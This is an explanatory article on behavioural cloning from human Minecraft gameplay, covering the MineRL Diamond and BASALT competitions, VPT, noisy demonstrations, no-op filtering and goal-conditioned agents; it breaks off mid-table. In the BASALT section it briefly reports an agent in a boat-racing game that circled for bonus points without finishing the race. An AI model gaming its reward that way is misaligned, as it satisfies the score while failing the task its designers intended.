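# How behavioural cloning from human Minecraft gameplay fails, and what has been tried to fix it

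## Minecraft as a test of learning from human play

Behavioural cloning trains an agent to predict what a person did next from what that person saw. It needs only recordings of people, with no score to maximise and no trial and error. Researchers have applied it to aircraft, self-driving cars and board games, and a series of public competitions has tested it in Minecraft since 2019. Agents cloned from human Minecraft players cross hills, swim and chop trees much as people do, but they often fail to finish a task.

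### The game and the interface

Minecraft is a first-person game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks. The game generates each new world from a random number called the seed. Players break blocks to collect materials, place blocks to build, craft tools, and fight or flee from monsters. The game sets no single objective, but much of it has a fixed order because most items require other items first. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to mine stone. In *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) counted 371 items linked in this way and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to cover them all.

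On a computer, the player walks and jumps with the keyboard and turns the view with the mouse. The player left-clicks to attack or to break the block in front of them, and right-clicks to place a block or use the item in hand. To craft, the player drags materials into a grid in a menu. Game time advances at 20 ticks per second, and a single useful act can take many ticks. To get one log from a tree without tools, the player holds the left button for about three seconds, or 60 ticks.

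MineRL is both a dataset of recorded human play and the software through which an agent plays Minecraft. Guss and colleagues collected the recordings by running a public game server and storing the messages that passed between it and each player's computer. They could then re-render a session at another resolution or with different textures. For each game tick, a recording contains an observation (the image on the player's screen, the inventory and other facts about the game) and an action (the keys pressed, the change in camera angle and any menu use).

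An agent in the diamond competitions received much less information than a human player does. It was given a 64×64-pixel image and a count of the relevant items in its inventory, and it chose an action twenty times a second. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) lists the parts of that action as a continuous camera adjustment, on-or-off movement keys, and separate commands to place, craft or smelt a given item. The agent could therefore craft an item with one command, without opening a menu or dragging anything.

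The interface changed in 2022, when OpenAI released a Minecraft model that plays through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) report in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that the software shrinks a 640 by 360 image to 128 by 128, the smallest size at which they could still make out the menus. The model gets no separate list of its inventory. To craft, it has to open the crafting menu and move a cursor across it, with each mouse movement rounded to one of 11 steps per axis. Crafting takes far more actions than in the older interface, so success rates from the two are not comparable.

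### How a recording becomes a training example

A demonstration is one recorded human episode, stored as a sequence of observations and actions. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an observation and returns a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy's parameters so that it assigns high probability to the actions people took.

Each training example pairs the observation at a single tick with the player's action. In one example, a tree trunk fills the middle of the image, the inventory is empty, and the player is holding down the left mouse button without moving the mouse. The observation is 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers for the pixel colours, plus a zero for each item the player does not have. The action is a list of values such as attack 1, forward 0, jump 0 and camera change (0, 0). The example does not include the player's reason for attacking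 the tree, which may be to make a pickaxe, or the fact that the player has been attacking it for one second and needs two more. The following ticks yield almost identical pairs until the log breaks.

Suppose now that the half-trained policy gives "attack" a probability of 0.6 on this image. The loss for the example is the negative natural logarithm of that number, −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Had the policy given "attack" 0.9, the loss would be 0.11; had it given 0.05, the loss would be 3.0. Over a whole set of M examples, with observations o, recorded actions a and network parameters θ, training minimises the average:

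L(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ)

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives this loss from the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded actions if the policy had chosen them. If the examples are independent, the likelihood is the product of their separate probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Training then repeatedly takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − α∇L, where α sets the size of the step.

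The assumption of independence is false for a game, because successive actions are linked. A player who spends sixty ticks at one tree has made something closer to one decision than to sixty, and Santana acknowledges that the simplification ignores such links. A policy can recover some of them if its input includes past observations. Baker and colleagues use the same loss but condition each prediction on all observations up to that tick, π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), whereas the cloning baseline for the first BASALT competition received only the current image.

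The loss measures how well the policy predicts the players' actions. If players facing a certain view attack 70 per cent of the time and walk on 30 per cent of the time, a policy minimises the loss by assigning those actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The loss has no term for collecting wood or diamonds, or for succeeding at a task. A cloned agent therefore does well at a task only to the extent that the recorded players did well at it and that imitating them tick by tick leads to the same result.

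### Predicting is not playing

The second condition is the problem. During training, the next image always comes from the recording, whatever action the policy predicted for the last one. If the policy predicts a poor action at tick 100, tick 101 still shows the result of the human player's sensible one. In a rollout, an episode in which the agent itself plays, each action changes what the agent sees next.

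The tree example shows that a policy can predict human actions well and still fail at the task. If the policy gives "attack" a probability of 0.95 on each of the 60 ticks, it predicts very well, with an average loss of about 0.05. But if the agent samples its action from those probabilities at every tick, the chance of 60 attacks in a row is 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6 per cent. With 0.99 per tick it is 55 per cent. A slip of this kind does little harm, since the tree is still there and the agent can start again. Other slips are worse, such as a stray turn of the camera that leaves the agent looking at a patch of leaves from an angle no player in the recordings ever held, where the policy has had no practice choosing an action. As Santana describes it, the agent does something the human would not have done, which takes it somewhere less familiar still, and its accuracy falls further.

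Low loss is therefore weak evidence of good play, and the two can even move in opposite directions. During training, Baker and colleagues tested their model on held-out recordings of players they had hired. The loss on these recordings began to rise after the seventh pass through the training data, but the number of items the model collected when it played did not noticeably drop. They caution that the hired players may have played differently from the people in the training videos, which would account for part of the gap. Either way, researchers can only be sure how an agent plays by letting it play, and the competitions gave them two ways to score the result.

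### MineRL Diamond

In the MineRL Diamond competitions, which ran from 2019 to 2021, an agent started with no items at a random place in a new world and had to obtain a diamond. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, chose this task because an agent has practically no chance of finding a diamond by acting at random. Diamonds are two to ten times rarer than other ores, and the agent must obtain eleven other items first. An episode ended when the agent obtained the diamond or died, or after 18,000 ticks (15 minutes of play).

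In each episode, the agent earned a reward the first time it obtained each item in the chain. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) gives the reward values below, and the running totals are sums of those values.

| Item | How a player gets it | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Break part of a tree | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | Craft from logs | 2 | 3 |
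| Stick | Craft from planks | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft at the table from planks and sticks | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | Mine with the wooden pickaxe | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | Craft at the table from stone | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft at the table from stone and sticks | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in the furnace | 128 | 291 |
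| Iron pickaxe | Craft at the table from ingots and sticks | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | Mine with the iron pickaxe | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A team's score was its agent's average total reward over 100 episodes. The organisers made the rewards rise steeply to favour agents that got close to a diamond over agents that collected wood reliably. The steep rise also makes the average hard to interpret. An agent that reaches the wooden pickaxe in every episode scores 19, close to the 15.7 scored by an agent that finds a single diamond in 100 episodes and does nothing in the other 99. The share of episodes in which an agent obtains each item is therefore more informative than the score.

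The rules restricted training more than play. The organisers wanted methods that would carry over to problems such as robotics, where practice is expensive, so they limited how much an agent could practise by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. The limit was eight million ticks of play, or about 110 hours (444 full-length episodes). Learning from the human recordings did not count towards it, which gave every team a reason to use them. In the 2019 final the organisers retrained each team's program from random starting values, for at most 144 hours, in a version of the game with textures the team had never seen. By 2021 the time limit for training was four days on one graphics card, and the organisers had also scrambled the observations and actions so that no person could read them.

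Those measures kept out hand-written behaviour. A program could not, for example, switch from one learned policy to another once it had counted enough logs. In 2021 the organisers added an introductory track that allowed almost anything, including fixed sequences of commands and unlimited practice. Scores from that track are much higher, but they are weak evidence about cloning because the successful entries relied on hand-written knowledge or far more practice.

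### BASALT

A program can easily detect a diamond and give a reward for it, but many things people want done are harder to score. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to circle for bonus points in a boat-racing game without ever finishing the race, because the score its designers wrote did not capture what they wanted. The 2021 and 2022 BASALT competitions dropped the score and defined each task by a few sentences in English, a starting situation and a set of human demonstrations. The table shows the 2022 limits.

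| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Start on a plain, look for a cave without digging down to one, and end the episode once inside | 3 minutes (3,600 ticks) |
| Make a waterfall | Start in the mountains with a bucket of water, build a beautiful waterfall, move to where the view of it is good, and end the episode as if taking a photograph | 5 minutes (6,000 ticks) |
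| Pen animals | Next to a village house, fence in at least two animals of one kind, with a gate, and do no harm to the village | 5 minutes (6,000 ticks) |
| Build a village house | Build a new house in the style of the village, do no harm, and then turn slowly to show the walls and roof | 12 minutes (14,400 ticks) |

In all four tasks, the agent decides when it is done. In 2022 it signalled this by pressing the Escape key. In 2021 it threw a snowball, according to AIcrowd, which hosted the competitions. A simple program cannot check some of the requirements, especially "beautiful" and "in the style of the village". Teams could use any method, but were limited to a total of four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks.

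Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting point and picked the one that had done better, or called a draw. The organisers turned thousands of these verdicts into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system that Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006. TrueSkill estimates each agent's skill as a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the mean is. A win raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's, and both shift more when the earlier ratings made that result unlikely. A draw moves the two means closer together. The standard deviation shrinks as an agent plays more matches. Shah and colleagues report that in 2021 it was still about 0.7 for a typical entry, so a difference of a few tenths between two agents on one task does not show which was better.

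The four tasks had separate ratings, which the organisers then put on a common scale. With x for an agent's mean rating on a task, and μ and σ for the average and spread of all the entries' ratings on it, the scaled score is

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

The "max" keeps small differences from being inflated on a task where every agent behaves alike. If the ratings there have a spread of only 0.2, an agent that is 0.4 above the average would score 2.0 under ordinary scaling, and noise in that one task might decide the competition. With the floor of 1, the agent scores 0.4. The 2022 competition kept the same formula (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). These scores are relative to the average of that year's entries, so an agent can score zero without completing any of the task. For an outside reference, the 2022 organisers rated two human players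 and a random agent alongside the entries.

### VPT, the starting model of 2022

Teams in the second BASALT competition no longer had to teach an agent to walk, because they started from VPT (Video PreTraining), an OpenAI model by Baker and colleagues. There is a lot of Minecraft video online, but it does not record which keys the player pressed, and behavioural cloning needs those actions. OpenAI therefore paid people to play while software logged their keys, and trained a first model on 1,962 hours of this material to work out the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, since the later frames show the result. The first model identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy, and the team used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained VPT on these labels by ordinary behavioural cloning.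 VPT has half a billion parameters, and its training took about nine days on 720 graphics cards. It imitated a broad range of human play but could not be instructed to do a particular task. It chopped trees, swam and hunted, but made only 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, against 5.44 for the hired players. Such a model can be made more specialised by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of recordings. The organisers' baseline for 2022 was VPT fine-tuned by cloning on the demonstrations for each task.

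### Where cloning goes wrong

The behavioural cloning loss gives a clumsy player's actions the same weight as an expert's, so an agent trained on recordings of mixed quality plays unevenly. Players also pause, fidget and wander, and a cloned agent learns these habits along with the skill. If some players pass a tree on the left and others on the right, an agent whose outputs blend the two can walk into the trunk. An agent that receives its recent past as input may learn to repeat its last action and neglect what is on the screen. The version of a model with the lowest loss is often not the one that plays best. When the agent plays, a small mistake can lead it into situations that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. Missing a step such as crafting a pickaxe, which takes only a few ticks of a demonstration, blocks all later progress towards a diamond. Players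 signal that they have finished only once in a demonstration thousands of ticks long, so an agent may wander off after building its waterfall, or signal that it has finished before it has begun.

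## Checking the recordings for uneven skill and noise

A cloned policy learns to reproduce the flaws in its training recordings, including the actions of lost players and key presses that the software logged incorrectly. Anyone who trains on recordings therefore needs to know who made them, what instructions the players received, and what went wrong during recording.

### The main sets of recordings

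MineRL-v0, the dataset behind the diamond competitions, holds more than 500 hours of play from 1,002 player sessions. Guss and colleagues recruited players through public Minecraft server lists. Players gave consent on a web page, installed a plugin that recorded the game, picked a task and earned in-game money in proportion to the reward. In open-ended survival play, which has no reward, the money depended only on how long they played. The dataset contains over 60 million observation-action pairs. It comes in four renderings of the same play (two image sizes, each with two sets of textures), so downloading all four adds no new human behaviour.

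For BASALT 2021 the organisers recorded new demonstrations with the same software, but far fewer of them. In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) report that there were 40 to 80 per task and that some players did not complete the task. Their team, KAIROS, which won that year, had also tried plain cloning and blamed its weak results on too little high-quality data.

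The 2022 set is much larger. Twenty paid players, who had all recorded Minecraft for other projects before, made most of it between April and July of that year, and three organisers added some of their own play. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which released the recordings publicly, reports 13,928 videos, 361 hours and 26 million pairs. Some demonstrations span several video files, so there are fewer episodes (13,128) than videos.

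| Task | Episodes | Hours | Average length | Ended by the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds | 93% |
| Make a waterfall | 4,176 | 97 | 84 seconds | 98% |
| Pen animals | 2,708 | 89 | 119 seconds | 95% |
| Build a village house | 778 | 85 | 391 seconds | 92% |

### Players of different skill

Guss and colleagues judged skill by speed. For each task, they classed a demonstration as expert if it was faster than the average completion time of players with at least five years of Minecraft experience. Most demonstrations met this standard. The team kept the rest, which came from beginners and intermediate players, so that researchers could also study imperfect demonstrations. Speed is a rough measure of skill because every world is random, and a skilled player who starts far from any tree will be slow.

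A simple mixture shows what happens to a clone of players with mixed skill. Suppose that 70 of 100 players are competent and 30 are lost. For a given view o, let π_C(a | o) be the probability that a competent player takes action a, and π_L(a | o) the probability that a lost player does. The policy with the lowest loss is a weighted average of the two:

π(a | o) = w(o) π_C(a | o) + (1 − w(o)) π_L(a | o)

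Here w(o) is competent players' share of the recorded ticks with that view. Suppose the competent players turn left at a fork in a valley, towards a cave, and the lost ones turn right. If w(o) = 0.7, the agent turns left 70 per cent of the time.

The clone does as well as the average player at a single fork, but it can do much worse over a whole task. A competent player chooses correctly at every fork, while an agent that sees only the current image has a separate 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly at each one. If the task takes ten correct choices in a row, 70 of the 100 players succeed, but the clone succeeds in only 2.8 per cent of its episodes (0.7 to the power of 10). An agent that also receives its past observations can be more consistent, because competent play so far makes further competent play more likely. Even a perfect predictor of this kind would fail in about 30 per cent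 of its episodes.

The weight w(o) also depends on the number of ticks recorded, not the number of players. Suppose each competent player finds a cave in one minute (1,200 ticks) and each lost player wanders until the three-minute limit (3,600 ticks). The 70 competent players then contribute 84,000 training examples and the 30 lost players 108,000, so lost players supply 56 per cent of the data. In places that only lost players visit, w(o) is close to zero, and an agent that strays there has only their actions to copy.

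### Attempts that failed or never ended

In the last column of the table above, which Milani and colleagues label as a success rate, a demonstration counts as a success if the player ended the episode by hand instead of dying or running out of time. They did not check every video for a cave or a waterfall.

This rule mislabels demonstrations in both directions. One cave demonstration ends in under two seconds, probably because the player pressed Escape by accident, and it counts as a success. In 67 others, the player finds a cave but explores it, leaves and looks for another instead of pressing Escape. These count as failures, although each contains a good search for a cave. So do the demonstrations in which a few players built their waterfall and then stood looking at it for three minutes until time ran out.

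The organisers estimated that such oddities made up under 1 per cent of all episodes and expected them to have little effect on training. Ordinary unfinished attempts are more common, and they make up a larger share of the footage than of the episodes. About 7 per cent of the cave demonstrations did not end with the player's signal. If all of them had run to the three-minute limit, they would fill about a fifth of the cave footage, but the true share is lower because some of those players died early.

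A failed attempt can still contain good play. If a player searches well for two minutes and then falls into a ravine, the recording contains about 2,400 useful examples and a few harmful ones, which a single label for the whole episode cannot separate.

### Different routes to the same goal

Recordings of two skilled players can also contradict each other. Guss and colleagues charted the order in which players obtained items on the way to a diamond. Some steps always came in the same order, but players who could not find an early item took longer routes. In *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft*, Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues (2020) found that during training their policy's loss on players it had not seen rose, while the reward it earned in the game kept improving. They concluded that people play too differently for a model to predict one player reliably from others.

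Recordings that show different good routes are not faulty, although a policy that blends two of them may follow neither. Filtering out poor play can remove these recordings too. If a team scored each demonstration by how well a trained model predicts it and dropped the lowest-scoring ones, it would discard recordings of skilled players with unusual habits along with those of players who were lost.

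### Recordings that do not match what happened

Some faults come from the recording software. The BASALT 2022 recorder started a new file every five minutes, so one house demonstration can span three files. A training script that treats each file as a separate episode will present a half-built house as the start of the task. Different episodes can share an identifier, so file names alone do not show which files belong together. The Escape key does not reliably mark the end of an episode either, because players also press it to close their inventory. The organisers therefore join two files if they share an identifier, the first is exactly five minutes long, and the player did not press Escape in it with all menus closed. By their own inspection, this rule is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. In one cave recording, the video runs for over three minutes but the action log covers only 20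 seconds. A script that filled the gap with blank actions would teach the agent to do nothing while the view moves.

Other mismatches arise because the player and the agent have different controls. Agents in BASALT 2021, like those in the diamond competitions, did not use the crafting menu, so the organisers converted the players' menu actions into the agent's format before releasing the demonstrations (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). The agent can copy the converted actions, but the player spent several seconds in a menu that the agent never opens.

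Teams often introduce further mismatches between actions and images when they simplify the controls. Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, removed five actions from the data, including walking backwards and sideways. In the edited data, a player who backs away from a cliff appears to press nothing while the scene recedes. The team gave its agent only the current image, partly to keep it from seeing this unexplained movement.

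The same team reduced the mouse to three options per axis: turn one way, turn the other way, or stay still. They recorded a turn only if the player moved the view by more than one degree in a tick, and the agent then turned by a fixed two degrees. If a player looks around slowly, at half a degree per tick for two seconds, the view swings by 20 degrees, but all 40 training examples are labelled as no mouse movement. A flick of ten degrees in one tick is reduced to a turn of two degrees.

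Amiranashvili and colleagues gave their agent much larger turns, of 22.5 degrees. Players usually turn gradually, so the researchers looked at three ticks together and recorded a turn if the view moved more than 11.25 degrees over those ticks. The slow look around in the example would still not be recorded.

### What filtering achieved

Several competition teams filtered their demonstrations, but their published results do not show how much the filters helped.

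Amiranashvili and colleagues kept only the demonstrations in which the player reached the goal within the time limit. They came second in the 2019 diamond competition without letting their agent practise in the game. They later compared network sizes, loss functions and ways of altering the images, but they did not compare training with and without the failed attempts.

In 2021 the team SneakySquids removed below-average demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to predict the players' actions in the rest. Their agent came third in the research track with a score of 14.35. In their report on the competition, Kanervisto and colleagues do not say how the team measured quality or give a score for the same model trained without the filter. They mention only a comparison of GPT-2, with its language training, against similar networks that started from random values, which learned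 more slowly and scored lower.

The winners of that track, team X3, filtered for agreement between players instead of skill. Lin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *JueWu-MC*, describe the method, which they used for crafting a wooden pickaxe:

1. Take the part of each demonstration in which the player crafts the item, and find the commonest sequence of actions.
2. Keep the demonstrations that follow this sequence and discard the rest.
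3. Train ten policies on different subsets of what remains.
4. When the agent plays, let the ten policies vote on each action.

Agreement is a reasonable test for crafting, because the recipe is fixed and departures from the usual sequence are often mistakes. It would be a poor test for exploring, where the best direction depends on the terrain. Lin and colleagues' system did clearly worse when they trained it without this component, but they removed the filter and the vote together, so the drop could be due to either. They also found that for crafting a furnace, where the agent chose among only three groups of actions, choosing at random worked about as well as the whole method.

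The three winning teams of BASALT 2021 changed their data in other ways. According to Shah and colleagues, KAIROS masked everything except movement to train its navigation policy, the second-place team deleted the ticks on which players did nothing, and the third put a threshold on camera movements and discarded contradictory key presses. Shah and colleagues don't report that any of the three selected demonstrations by skill or success.

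An early result in the MineRL paper suggests that recordings of skilled players are not enough to train a good agent. Guss and colleagues trained a cloned agent only on expert demonstrations of tree chopping, a task in which human players collect 64 logs. The agent averaged 0.75 logs, fewer than the 3.81 of an agent that pressed keys at random. Amiranashvili and colleagues later came close to the maximum on the same task with recordings from the same dataset. They used a different network, set of actions and training method, so the comparison does not show which change made the difference, but the players' skill cannot explain the first agent's failure.

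### What a filter throws away

The strongest reason to keep recordings of weaker players is that they show how to recover from mistakes. A cloned agent makes mistakes that experts do not, so it needs these examples. Experts rarely walk into pits, for instance, so their recordings rarely show how to climb out of one. If 5 per cent of 700 expert demonstrations and 25 per cent of 300 weaker ones included an escape from a pit, removing the weaker ones would cut the data by 30 per cent but the number of demonstrations with an escape by 68 per cent, from 110 to 35.

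Those figures are invented, and the competition papers do not measure this loss, though some of their results fit the argument. Amiranashvili and colleagues' best agent obtained a stone pickaxe in 82 per cent of episodes. When it failed, it was typically stuck in a region without trees, or underground without the materials to go on. Its training data excluded every player who had failed to reach the goal in time, and many of those players would have been in similar positions. But some of these positions may be impossible to escape, and the failed players' recordings do not necessarily show how to escape the others.

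The same researchers have better evidence that more data helps. They added the separate tree-chopping demonstrations to their training data. These lacked the inventory information that the agent expected, so the researchers copied inventories from random early moments in other players' games. Even with these artificial inventories, the extra data improved the agent's results by a large margin. They concluded that the amount of data could still be limiting cloning, even with a dataset as large as MineRL-v0. Discarding a third of the recordings could therefore do harm even if those recordings are worse than the rest.

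Trimming a recording is often better than deleting it. The 67 episodes in which the player found a cave and kept exploring are good examples until the player enters it. A team can also drop the minutes in which a player wanders aimlessly and keep the climb out of the ravine. Trimming takes more work because somebody has to find where to cut each video. Another remedy is to add training by trial and error, which pure cloning lacks. Lin and colleagues note that most methods for imperfect demonstrations rely on such practice in the game to deal with the noise.

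### An audit before training

Simple counts can help identify recordings that need checking. Milani and colleagues suggest the length of the episode, the number of ticks with a movement key down and the number of right-clicks, which roughly tracks how many blocks the player placed. A typical house takes about 180 right-clicks, so a house demonstration with none is almost certainly a failure. The counts cannot replace watching the video, because even a very short episode can be a success. Besides the accidental two-second cave episode, the 2022 recordings include one of under three seconds in which the player started beside a cave and entered it.

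A team with a new set of recordings could proceed as follows:

1. Join split files into whole episodes, and check that each video and its log of actions have the same length.
2. Convert the actions to the agent's controls, then add up the converted camera turns over a few seconds of play and compare the total with how far the view really moved. Do the same for walking.
3. Sort the episodes by length, movement and right-clicks, and watch the ones at both ends of each list, plus a random sample from the middle.
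4. Label the outcome from what the video shows, not from how the episode ended. Mark the point where a good attempt goes wrong or a finished one carries on.
5. Count how many ticks, not how many episodes, come from each player and each outcome.
6. Test any filter on its own. Train one agent on the filtered data and another on a random selection of the same size, repeat both several times, and compare how the agents play. A third agent trained on all the data shows whether discarding anything was worthwhile.

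## Human habits the agent should not copy

Skilled players also do many things that do not help with the task, such as stopping to think, looking around, jumping as they walk and swapping tools for no reason. The behavioural cloning loss counts every tick equally, so correctly predicting a pause lowers it as much as correctly predicting the blow that breaks a log. An agent that copies these habits predicts people correctly but plays worse. Causal confusion is a different failure, in which the agent learns the wrong cause for a person's action.

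Some habits help a person but not the agent. A player may stop for two seconds to decide where to go, but standing still doesn't help the agent choose its next action, which it computes from its input. A player can also look around and remember what they saw, but an agent that receives only the current image keeps no record of earlier ones.

The best measurements concern no-ops, the ticks on which a player presses nothing and does not move the camera. Reports of needless jumping, looking around and tool swapping are mostly anecdotes. Kanervisto and colleagues found that players jump on 3.5 per cent of ticks in the diamond recordings, but this count does not distinguish jumps onto a ledge from jumps made out of boredom. Copying human habits also does not guarantee human-like play. Shah and colleagues report that the 2021 BASALT prize for the most human-like behaviour went to a hybrid agent.

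### Standing still

Baker and colleagues found that the most common action in human play was the no-op, or doing nothing, at 35 per cent of all actions. A player may be waiting for something in the game, pausing between actions or fetching a glass of water. The team's early behavioural cloning models did nothing far more often than people did, frequently on more than 95 per cent of ticks.

A no-op hardly changes the picture. If an agent sees only the current image, and that image makes a no-op likely, the next image will be almost the same and make a no-op just as likely. Suppose the policy gives the no-op a probability of 0.9. The result depends on how the agent turns probabilities into an action:

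- **Sampling.** The agent acts on one tick in ten. The chance that it does nothing for three seconds is 0.9 to the power of 60, or 0.2 per cent, so it rarely stands still for long. But it cannot chop a tree, which takes about 60 attacks in a row. Even if "attack" has all of the remaining 0.1, the chance of 60 in a row is 10⁻⁶⁰.
- **Taking the likeliest action.** The agent does nothing on every tick. Unless something else changes the picture, such as a passing animal or nightfall, it stands there until the episode ends.

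An agent that always takes the most likely action can freeze even when the probability of the no-op is much lower than 0.9. If the no-op has a probability of 0.35 and the other 0.65 is spread over many combinations of keys and mouse movements, each below 0.35, the agent still does nothing.

An agent that also receives past observations can tell how long it has been standing still, but it may not learn when to move again, because people often resume for reasons that never appear on the screen. A small error in predicting the end of a pause could produce an agent that does almost nothing. In an invented example, players begin a pause on 2.7 per cent of their active ticks and, once paused, have a 0.95 chance of staying paused for another tick. Their pauses last 20 ticks on average, and no-ops make up 35 per cent of their play. If an agent begins pauses equally often but continues them with a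 probability of 0.99, its share of no-ops rises to 73 per cent, and with a probability of 0.999 it rises to 96 per cent.

### Deleting no-ops from the recordings

The usual remedy is to delete the no-ops before training. For an agent that sees only the current image, this ideally rescales the probabilities of all the other actions:

π′(a | o) = π(a | o) / (1 − π(no-op | o))

If the original policy gives the no-op a probability of 0.9, "attack" 0.08 and "forward" 0.02, the new policy gives "attack" 0.8 and "forward" 0.2.

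Baker and colleagues compared four versions of their training data: one with all the no-ops kept, one with all of them removed, one with only runs of three or more removed, and one with only runs of 21 or more removed. Filtering generally helped and raised every crafting rate they measured. Removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two filters, but they trained each model only once, so that difference could be noise. They found the difference after training their largest models and could not retrain them.

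The competition entries provide weaker evidence. Kanervisto and colleagues discarded every example in which the player took no action, and so did obsidian, the team that came second in BASALT 2021. Neither team's published account compares its agent with one trained on the unfiltered data. Obsidian also used a network with memory and a method that infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains the agent in the game to earn it, so its rank is weak evidence of the filter's effect.

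Deleting no-ops from the training data does not always remove them from the agent's play. Suppose half the players facing a certain view only attack and the other half only walk forward. A policy that predicts each key separately gives both keys a probability of 0.5, so it presses neither a quarter of the time. Baker and colleagues saw this in a model with a separate output for each key, which often produced no-ops although its training data contained none.

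A filter that removes idle ticks can also delete useful actions if a team applies it after simplifying the controls. If the simplified controls ignore slow turns, a player carefully aiming at a block appears to do nothing, and the filter would remove the aiming too.

### When waiting is the right act

Sometimes a player should wait, for instance while a furnace smelts ore or a monster passes. An agent trained without no-ops has few ways to do so. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, tried to keep such waiting in Crafter, a two-dimensional game with a similar chain of items. Their recordings come from programs that had learned the game by trial and error, and about half the steps are no-ops. They deleted all no-ops during sleep and, at other times, any run of fewer than 20. They kept longer runs in case these showed a player sheltering from monsters. This cut the share of no-ops to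 3 per cent and, they report, improved the cloned agent's performance.

Their filter deletes short pauses and keeps long ones, while the most successful filter for VPT did the reverse. This may be because their recordings come from a program and VPT's come from people. A person who pauses for a long time may have left the keyboard, but a long pause in a program's play is more likely to serve a purpose. Neither filter checks what is happening in the game. A filter that did could, for example, keep the no-ops that occur while a furnace is burning.

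Robotics researchers face the same choice. *SCAP* (2026) describes a filter that removes every step on which a robot is almost motionless, however brief the pause, and even if it comes just before or after the gripper moves. As a result, a fixed number of predicted steps no longer covers a fixed amount of time. A Minecraft agent with memory would have a similar problem if its training data were filtered this way, because a furnace would seem to finish almost at once.

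Another option is to leave the pauses in the data and interrupt the agent when it idles. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that robots trained by behavioural cloning often stop moving at critical points where the expert had paused or made small, precise movements. The researchers detect when the joints have barely moved for a set number of steps, then perturb the robot. They also use these stops to decide where to collect more data. The findings support the idea that cloned agents learn to pause from experts, but they don't show that random perturbations would help in Minecraft.

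### Blocking actions during play

A team can also leave a habit in the trained policy and prevent the agent from acting on it. In the 2019 diamond competition, Kanervisto and colleagues substituted a no-op whenever their agent chose to craft an axe or put away the item in its hand. An axe cuts trees faster but is not part of the item chain. Putting away the held item is more harmful, because the agent cannot mine stone or ore without a pickaxe in its hand.

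Even a very rare command can spoil many episodes. The agent repeated each action for four ticks, so it made up to 4,500 decisions per episode. If it had a one in 10,000 chance of putting its tool away at each decision, it would do so at least once in 36 per cent of full-length episodes. A person who does this by accident can take the tool out again at once. The agent had few examples of this to learn from, because all the commands for equipping items together appear in only 0.08 per cent of the recorded ticks.

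Kanervisto and colleagues write that blocking this command improved their results, but they give no figure. The third-placed team in BASALT 2021 removed sneaking and sprinting from its agent's options, but Shah and colleagues report no test of that change on its own. Blocking is easy and needs no retraining, but the programmer has to know which actions the agent will never need.

### Conditioning on a goal

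Filters and blocks work only on habits a programmer can identify in advance. They cannot stop an agent from wandering off, because each step of a pointless walk looks like a step of a useful one. According to *GROOT* (2023), VPT models rank low on a benchmark of Minecraft skills because they take no instructions.

Many later agents therefore receive a goal, g, as an extra input. *Optimus-2* (2025) describes this as changing the behavioural cloning policy from π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) to π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g), with the same loss. If the goal is to collect wood, the policy should then imitate people who were collecting wood and be less influenced by what people do in general.

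Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, added goals to VPT in four steps, of which only the last needed recordings labelled by hand:

1. Pick random moments in a recording.
2. Use MineCLIP, a model that matches Minecraft video with text, to turn the 16 frames up to each moment into a list of numbers. This is the goal for the ticks leading up to that moment.
3. Fine-tune VPT to predict the player's actions from the images and the goal.
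4. Train a second, small model to turn a written instruction into a goal of the same form. For this the researchers paired 2,000 instructions with clips of less than a second, then added more pairs automatically.

The resulting policy often ignored its goal and went back to VPT's usual behaviour. To correct this, the researchers calculate the probabilities of each action twice, with and without the goal, and exaggerate the difference. The new probability of an action is proportional to

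π(a | o, g)^(1+λ) / π(a | o)^λ

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In this invented example, the goal is to collect dirt:

| Action | Without the goal | With the goal, λ = 0 | With the goal, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
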